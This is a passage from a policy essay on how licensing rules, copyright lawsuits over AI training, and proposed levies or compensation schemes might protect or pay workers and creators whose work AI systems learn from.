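A law can protect the work of a whole profession, as a union contract can for the union's members. In August 2025, Illinois barred companies from offering therapy by AI unless a licensed professional provides it. Such a rule protects therapists from cheaper competition. It may also protect patients from bad advice, but patients who can't afford a therapist lose an alternative.

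Acemoglu and colleagues favour work that uses human skill, but they also want to loosen occupational licensing. They argue that AI could let nurse practitioners do work now reserved for doctors, and paralegals do some of the work of lawyers, but that the established professions would probably use licensing rules to stop them. The American Medical Association has for decades resisted a wider role for nurse practitioners. The economists cite a large body of research that generally finds licensing raises prices and has, at best, mixed effects on quality.

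The proposal would expose doctors and lawyers to the same fall in pay as the tax advisers in the earlier example. Gans remarks that doctors would hardly consider it pro-worker. Acemoglu and colleagues are less interested in protecting today's experts than their critics sometimes suggest, since they would let well-paid professionals lose some of their advantage so that more people can do skilled work.

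A state could keep one kind of rule without the other. It could require a qualified person to make the diagnosis and still let a nurse practitioner be that person. Doctors would lose some pay, patients would probably save money, and nurse practitioners would have more skilled work. Once AI could make the diagnosis alone, nurse practitioners would keep that work only as long as voters were willing to pay for a human.

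## Whether intellectual property rights would protect workers

Licensing rules and union contracts help people who already have a protected position. Many other workers would like to be paid when AI learns from their work, or to be able to refuse. A system that can write a thriller or plan an estate learned partly from the work of people who do those things for a living, and it now competes with them. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) objects that companies train models on a creator's life's work, and the models can then imitate the creator's style and voice. Nearly 10,000 writers protested by helping to publish *Don't Steal This Book*, which contains only their names, according to Tech Policy Press's *Copyright Law Wasn't Built for the AI Era*.

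This complaint is partly about fairness and partly about income, and the two don't always go together. A novelist whose pirated book helped train a chatbot may lose no sales, while an accountant may lose a career to a system trained on tax guides someone else wrote.

### Authors, employees and hired experts

Authors, journalists and illustrators have the clearest legal claim, because copyright in a published work belongs to the person who created it until they sell it. Many have sold it or given a publisher the right to license it.

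Employees usually don't own the copyright in what they write as part of their job. In the United States, it belongs to the employer from the start, so a software company can train a model on its engineers' code without asking them. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents who received an AI assistant trained on past conversations, particularly those of the best agents. On average, the agents resolved 15% more problems per hour. Less skilled and experienced agents resolved about 30% more, while the most skilled gained little speed and did slightly worse work. The economists asked whether firms should pay workers for such data, since the best agents contribute the most and benefit the least. Legally, a company that trains a model this way is mostly using its own property, though critics call it expertise theft.

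AI companies also hire doctors, lawyers and bankers to write test questions, model answers and scoring guides. Mercor, which recruits such experts, said in October 2025 that it was paying more than 30,000 contractors a total of over $1.5 million a day. That averages about $50 each, so many of them probably worked only a few hours or not at all on a typical day. These experts agree to the work, are paid for it and usually sign over the results, so intellectual property law would give them little extra protection.

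The other members of the profession may lose income. Suppose an AI company pays 500 tax accountants $20,000 each, or $10 million in total, to help train a system that lowers the pay of 100,000 tax accountants by $5,000 a year. The profession then loses $500 million every year. An accountant who refuses the job gives up $20,000 without preventing that loss, because the company can hire someone else.

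### What copyright covers

Copyright protects the particular way a person expresses something. US law excludes ideas, methods and facts, and courts don't treat a general style as anyone's property. An accountant who publishes a guide to selling a family business can stop others from reprinting it but not from following its advice. Most professionals benefit from this rule, because it lets a junior lawyer learn from a senior colleague's contracts and later open a competing firm.

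The law therefore does not stop a model from learning a method without reproducing the text. The lawsuits focus on an earlier step, since companies have to copy works to train on them. AI companies reply that this copying is fair use, an American defence that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, including whether it transforms the work into something new; the nature of the work; how much the defendant copied; and the effect on the market for the original.

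People have always been free to learn from others' work, and the case for treating AI differently is that human learning has limits. Tech Policy Press argues that the old rules were based on the assumption that no one could instantly memorise thousands of artists' works and produce variations on them. This is a good reason for new rules, but it would apply equally to ideas and methods, which few people want anyone to own.

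### The American lawsuits

By March 2026, copyright owners had filed 87 lawsuits against AI companies in the United States. Morrison Foerster's *AI Trends for 2026 Copyright Litigation* (February 2026) found that judges increasingly agreed that training a general-purpose model is highly transformative, which favours AI companies, but disagreed sharply about other issues.

The largest payment so far came from *Bartz v. Anthropic*. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training Claude on books was fair use, but that building a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, and another judge approved the settlement in July 2026. Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that the settlement pays about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, and that authors or publishers have claimed 91% of them.

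The Anthropic settlement compensates writers for piracy, not for training, so they could easily overestimate it as a precedent. Judge Alsup also allowed Anthropic to scan print books it had bought. At $30 a copy, buying all 482,000 books would have cost about $14.5 million, or 1% of the settlement. If other judges follow Alsup, companies that avoid piracy will only have to pay for one copy of each book.

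Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which thirteen authors had sued over the training of Meta's Llama models. According to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), Chhabria found the use highly transformative, so the plaintiffs needed a decisive win on market harm, and they had presented no evidence of it. Meta won, but Chhabria made clear that better evidence might have changed the result. The law professor Contreras (2026) summarizes Chhabria's view as that training is usually not fair use and that Meta won because of the plaintiffs' poor lawyering.

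Chhabria had in mind the harm of market dilution, in which large numbers of AI-generated works crowd out human ones even if they copy no passages. Suppose readers buy a million romance novels a year, divided equally among 1,000 human-written titles, so each sells 1,000 copies. AI then adds 1,000 titles that readers like just as much, and lower prices raise total sales to 1.2 million. Each title now sells 600 copies, so human authors lose 40% of their sales.

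Alsup had rejected this argument, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many competing books. Chhabria answered that teaching children is nothing like building a product that lets one person generate countless competing works in a fraction of the time.

*The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Kang, 2026) reviews later arguments about dilution. Kang works for Authors Alliance, a writers' group that calls dilution "ordinary competition" and warns that courts would later apply a dilution rule to other technologies. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that copyright gives Julia Quinn no right to keep AI-assisted romances off the market if readers choose them over her *Bridgerton* novels. On the other side, entertainment unions quote an early OpenAI employee who predicted that better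 models would make genre novelists more worried about AI replacing them on Amazon.

Dilution is the legal theory closest to what workers fear, because it concerns lost sales rather than copied sentences. This focus is also its weakness, because if a court compensated novelists for competition from AI, translators and accountants would have much the same economic complaint, but most of them own no copyright that would let them sue.

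Neither side has a final answer yet. The thirteen authors asked for permission to appeal in June 2026, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*, but at the end of July Contreras listed a trial on other issues and no early appeal. The publisher Entrepreneur Media's case is due to be the first of the related book-piracy cases against Meta to go to trial, on 3 May 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria moves the first Meta book-piracy trial up to May 3* (2026).

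The only appeals court to decide the question so far ruled against the AI company. ROSS, a start-up, built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from court opinions. It hired a contractor to write about 25,000 training memos, and the contractor took many of the questions in them from headnotes, the short summaries that editors write for Thomson Reuters' Westlaw research service. In September 2026, in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), the Third Circuit held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that the use was not fair. The court treated the dispute as an ordinary copyright case because ROSS meant to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose.

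The Third Circuit's ruling in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS may not apply far beyond the facts of the case. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, noted before the decision that ROSS's AI did not generate text, that legal summaries are less creative than novels, and that the two products competed more directly than a chatbot and a book do. Both sides of the copyright debate still expect the ruling to matter. Madigan (2026) takes the copyright owners' side in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, while Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the decision a disservice to fair use. ROSS has asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*.

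A bigger decision is pending in New York, where Judge Sidney Stein is considering whether OpenAI and Microsoft needed permission to train on books and news articles. The cases before him include suits by the Authors Guild and the New York Times. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) lists 56 briefs from outside groups. The Hollywood actors' and writers' unions and the economist Joseph Stiglitz back the copyright owners, while library associations, Authors Alliance and the Electronic Frontier Foundation back the AI companies.

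### What other governments have considered

Some governments are trying to settle the question with new laws. In December 2024, the British government proposed letting companies train AI on any work they could lawfully access unless its owner opted out. After protests from musicians and writers, it reported in March 2026 that it no longer preferred that option but did not choose another. The communications scholar Robin Mansell argues that the British debate favours large technology companies' interest in online data and neglects policies that would help both creative workers and innovation.

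An Australian Senate committee recommended in November 2024 that AI developers disclose the copyrighted works they use, license them and pay for them. It also wanted the government to look for a way for creators to be paid when companies sell AI output that draws on their work. A year later, the government ruled out a copyright exemption for AI training, so creators can still refuse permission to use their work, but they aren't guaranteed any money.

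In December 2025, an Indian government committee proposed letting AI developers train on any work they had lawfully accessed, with no opt-out for its owner. Developers would pay royalties to a central body, which would share them among creators.

### Five ways to pay people

| Proposal | Who could refuse | When payment falls due | What sets the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing under existing copyright | Copyright owner, if training is not fair use | Usually before training | Negotiation |
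| Learnright | Copyright owner | Usually before training | Negotiation |
| Levy | Nobody | As companies sell or use AI | Revenue or amount of use |
| Gans's compensation scheme | Nobody, or people who opt out | After AI has caused a loss | Lost profits above a threshold |
| Workers' rights over their data | Worker, unless the law only grants payment | When an employer uses the records | Law or collective bargaining |

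AI companies already buy licences to train on some works. In 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered authors $2,500 a book, half of a $5,000 fee, for letting an AI company train on their work for three years. Negotiating is practical with a publisher that controls thousands of titles but not with millions of bloggers. If finding and signing up each owner cost $100, a company that wanted works from 10 million owners would spend $1 billion before paying for any licences. *Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) assumes that such costs make negotiation impossible for the largest models.

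*Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* proposes giving copyright holders a new exclusive right, called a learnright, to license the use of their works for training AI, because AI can process vast amounts of material faster and more cheaply than people can. A learnright would make the fair use dispute irrelevant for training, but without a collective agency, licensing would involve the same negotiating costs. The right would also follow copyright ownership, so employees would gain nothing from work that belongs to their employer.

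Levies avoid negotiation. Germany has charged one on recording equipment since the 1960s, because the law could not stop people from copying music at home. Collecting societies share the money among artists. An AI levy could work the same way, with a fixed share of revenue going into a common fund. A charge on each use might also protect a few jobs. In the earlier example of an hour-long task, the firm switches to AI once compute costs less than $45, and a $5 levy would lower that limit to $40. The levy would make no difference where compute costs $10, as it soon will for many tasks. A one-off licence for training would affect the firm's choice even less, because it doesn't add to the cost of each extra task.

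Joshua Gans has proposed another approach, most recently in *Permission to Learn* (October 2026). AI companies could train on anything for free, but would later owe creators their lost profits above a threshold. An essay from the Rotman School of Management, where Gans teaches, describes such a scheme as insurance for creators that restores their incentives without hindering training. An abstract of Gans's research, posted on The Living Library, reports that compensating creators afterwards in this way can leave society as a whole better off than traditional copyright does.

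The scheme comes closest to replacing lost income, but the amount it pays depends heavily on what counts as a loss. Suppose a translator's annual profit drops from $60,000 to $40,000 and the threshold is $5,000. If the AI company is responsible for the whole drop, it owes $15,000. But the company could argue that it caused no loss, because the translator would have lost the same clients to a model trained only on the work of thousands of other translators. A useful scheme would have to count losses caused by the AI system as a whole and separate them from those of an ordinary bad year.

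The Rotman essay acknowledges that nobody could measure lost profits perfectly, and that smaller creators might still struggle to get paid. Free training would also override the wishes of people who object to AI on principle, so the essay considers an opt-out.

### Records that employers own

All but one of these proposals would pay the owners of published works. Rights over workers' data would cover the much larger group whose know-how is recorded in emails, call recordings and case files. European data protection law lets employees ask for a copy of the personal data their employer holds, but it doesn't entitle them to payment when that data improves an AI system.

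If employees could sign away the new right, many employers would make doing so a condition of the job. A law could prevent this. Since 1957, German employers who claim an employee's invention have had to pay reasonable compensation, which the employee can't waive in advance. The rule works reasonably well for inventions because a patent names its inventors, but it would be much harder to work out how much one support agent's conversations added to an assistant that learned from thousands of people.

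A company could also leave out the data of anyone who asked for too much. Although the agents' combined data are essential, any one agent's data are worth almost nothing, so workers would need to bargain as a group. They could agree on a share of the savings for everyone on the team, with more for those whose work the system learned from.

Even a strong right of this kind would help only workers at the firm whose files were used. If one accountancy firm paid its staff for their files, trained a system on those files and sold it to the whole industry, accountants at the other firms would get nothing.

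### Publishers, employers and the people who did the work

In the ROSS case, Thomson Reuters' editors read the court opinions and wrote the headnotes, but the company owns the copyright. Thomson Reuters also used the headnotes to train its own AI search tool. Copyright stopped a competitor from using the editors' work, but gave the editors no say over their employer's use of it.

Authors often have to share the money too. According to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website, if the claimants for a book disagree about how to divide a payment, it is left out of the first round, and a court-appointed neutral can decide if they don't reach agreement. Authors at least have a claim under the settlement, while writers whose scripts belong to a studio depend on their union contract, which so far promises discussions about training licences but no guaranteed fee.

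Marginal Revolution's *Gans and Doctorow on AI Copyright* (2025) approvingly quotes from a warning by the novelist Cory Doctorow to creative workers who cheer on lawsuits by big media companies. Doctorow argues that what is good for a worker's boss is rarely good for the worker. If there were a new right to license work for AI training, publishers could demand it in every contract, and new authors could rarely refuse. The unions that support the lawsuits evidently think licensing revenue gives them something to bargain over, and this is probably true where a union is strong.

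Lawmakers could instead give creators a share they can't sign away. European law does this for film and music rentals, where authors and performers keep a right to fair payment even after they transfer the rental right. The same rule for AI training would protect a novelist who signed a bad contract. It would not help people who never owned the copyright in their work, such as the Westlaw editors.

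### Dividing the money

The Anthropic settlement is the largest pool so far, but it is a one-time payment that doesn't come close to replacing the income from a career. Its $1.5 billion, divided among 482,000 books, comes to about $3,100 per book before legal costs. If author and publisher split that equally, the author gets about $1,550 per book, or $15,500 for ten books. The administrators planned to send about 70% in a first instalment due in late November 2026, so an author with one book would receive roughly $1,090 at first.

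A yearly pool would do more, but the amount each person received would depend on how many people shared it. Suppose AI companies paid $10 billion a year, nearly seven times the whole settlement. If all of it went to the same books, each would earn about $20,700 a year and its author about $10,400. An author with several books on the list would receive a substantial income. But AI was trained on far more than books, and if every knowledge worker in the United States had an equal claim, about 100 million people would receive $100 each. In the extreme scenario for 2030 described earlier, knowledge workers lose about 9% of GDP in pay, nearly 300 times this pool.

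A pool could pay according to how much each work contributed, but nobody has a reliable way to measure this. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) explains that courts would face the same difficulty. Copyright owners can claim profits that an infringer made from their work, so judges would have to decide how much of an AI output's value came from one training work, how much from all the others, and how much from the algorithm.

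Licence fees can be fair even if they are small. *Position* (2026) argues that AI developers save money by not paying for licences while rights holders receive nothing, and that courts should take away those gains. This argument is about returning what was taken, so the right amount doesn't depend on what the creator will lose in future. Creators who need an income for the next twenty years need something closer to wage insurance or a share in a public fund.

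### Training on what is free

Owners can demand a high price only if AI companies can't do without their work. OpenAI told a British parliamentary committee in 2024 that training today's leading models without copyrighted material would be impossible. *Position* cites research which found that a small amount of high-quality data, such as professional journalism and curated books, contributes disproportionately to a model's performance.

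Other evidence suggests that companies have alternatives. In 2025 a group of researchers released the Common Pile, eight terabytes of text that is in the public domain or openly licensed, and trained two models on it with 7 billion parameters each. Both performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size. But those Llama models were two years old or more and much smaller than the best systems, so the result doesn't show how much a leading developer would lose by training only on such text.

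Much of the knowledge behind office work has no copyright in the United States, including statutes, tax rules and court opinions. ROSS had about ten million opinions to search and used the headnotes only as a convenient way to frame questions. It could have paid lawyers to write the questions from scratch. AI companies now do this routinely through firms like Mercor, so stronger copyright might shift spending from publishers to hired experts without slowing the automation of legal research.

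The economics commentary that Bowdoin College hosts distinguishes the market for training data from the market for finished works, and argues that AI companies earn their money from prediction rather than by taking readers from newspapers. That argument fits a model that drafts spreadsheet formulas, but it is weaker for a chatbot that summarises the morning's news or an image generator that replaces a paid illustration. Steady licence fees are most likely for owners of works that AI directly replaces and that nobody can recreate cheaply, such as current reporting.

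### The cost to smaller companies

Paying creators also raises costs for anyone trying to compete with the largest AI companies. A university or start-up could not have afforded Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. ROSS is now defunct, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*, while Thomson Reuters, the established company it challenged, still sells AI search. If only a few companies could afford to train leading models, the wealth that replaces wages would go to fewer owners.

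Companies that trained before any new law would also keep an advantage. *Position* points out that deleting the copied files after training does not remove what the model has learned. A fee that applied only to future training would therefore burden newcomers more than the companies that created the problem.

The Open Markets Institute, a think tank that campaigns against monopolies, argues instead in its brief for the news publishers that OpenAI's unlicensed copying is itself a competition problem. A newspaper that pays reporters can't easily compete with a company that gets the reporting for free, and if the newspaper closes, chatbots will have fewer facts to repeat.

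A levy on revenue would do less harm to newcomers than fees due before training. At 3%, a start-up with $1 million in sales would pay $30,000, and a company with $100 billion would pay $3 billion. No levy would be due on free open models until someone sold a service based on them.
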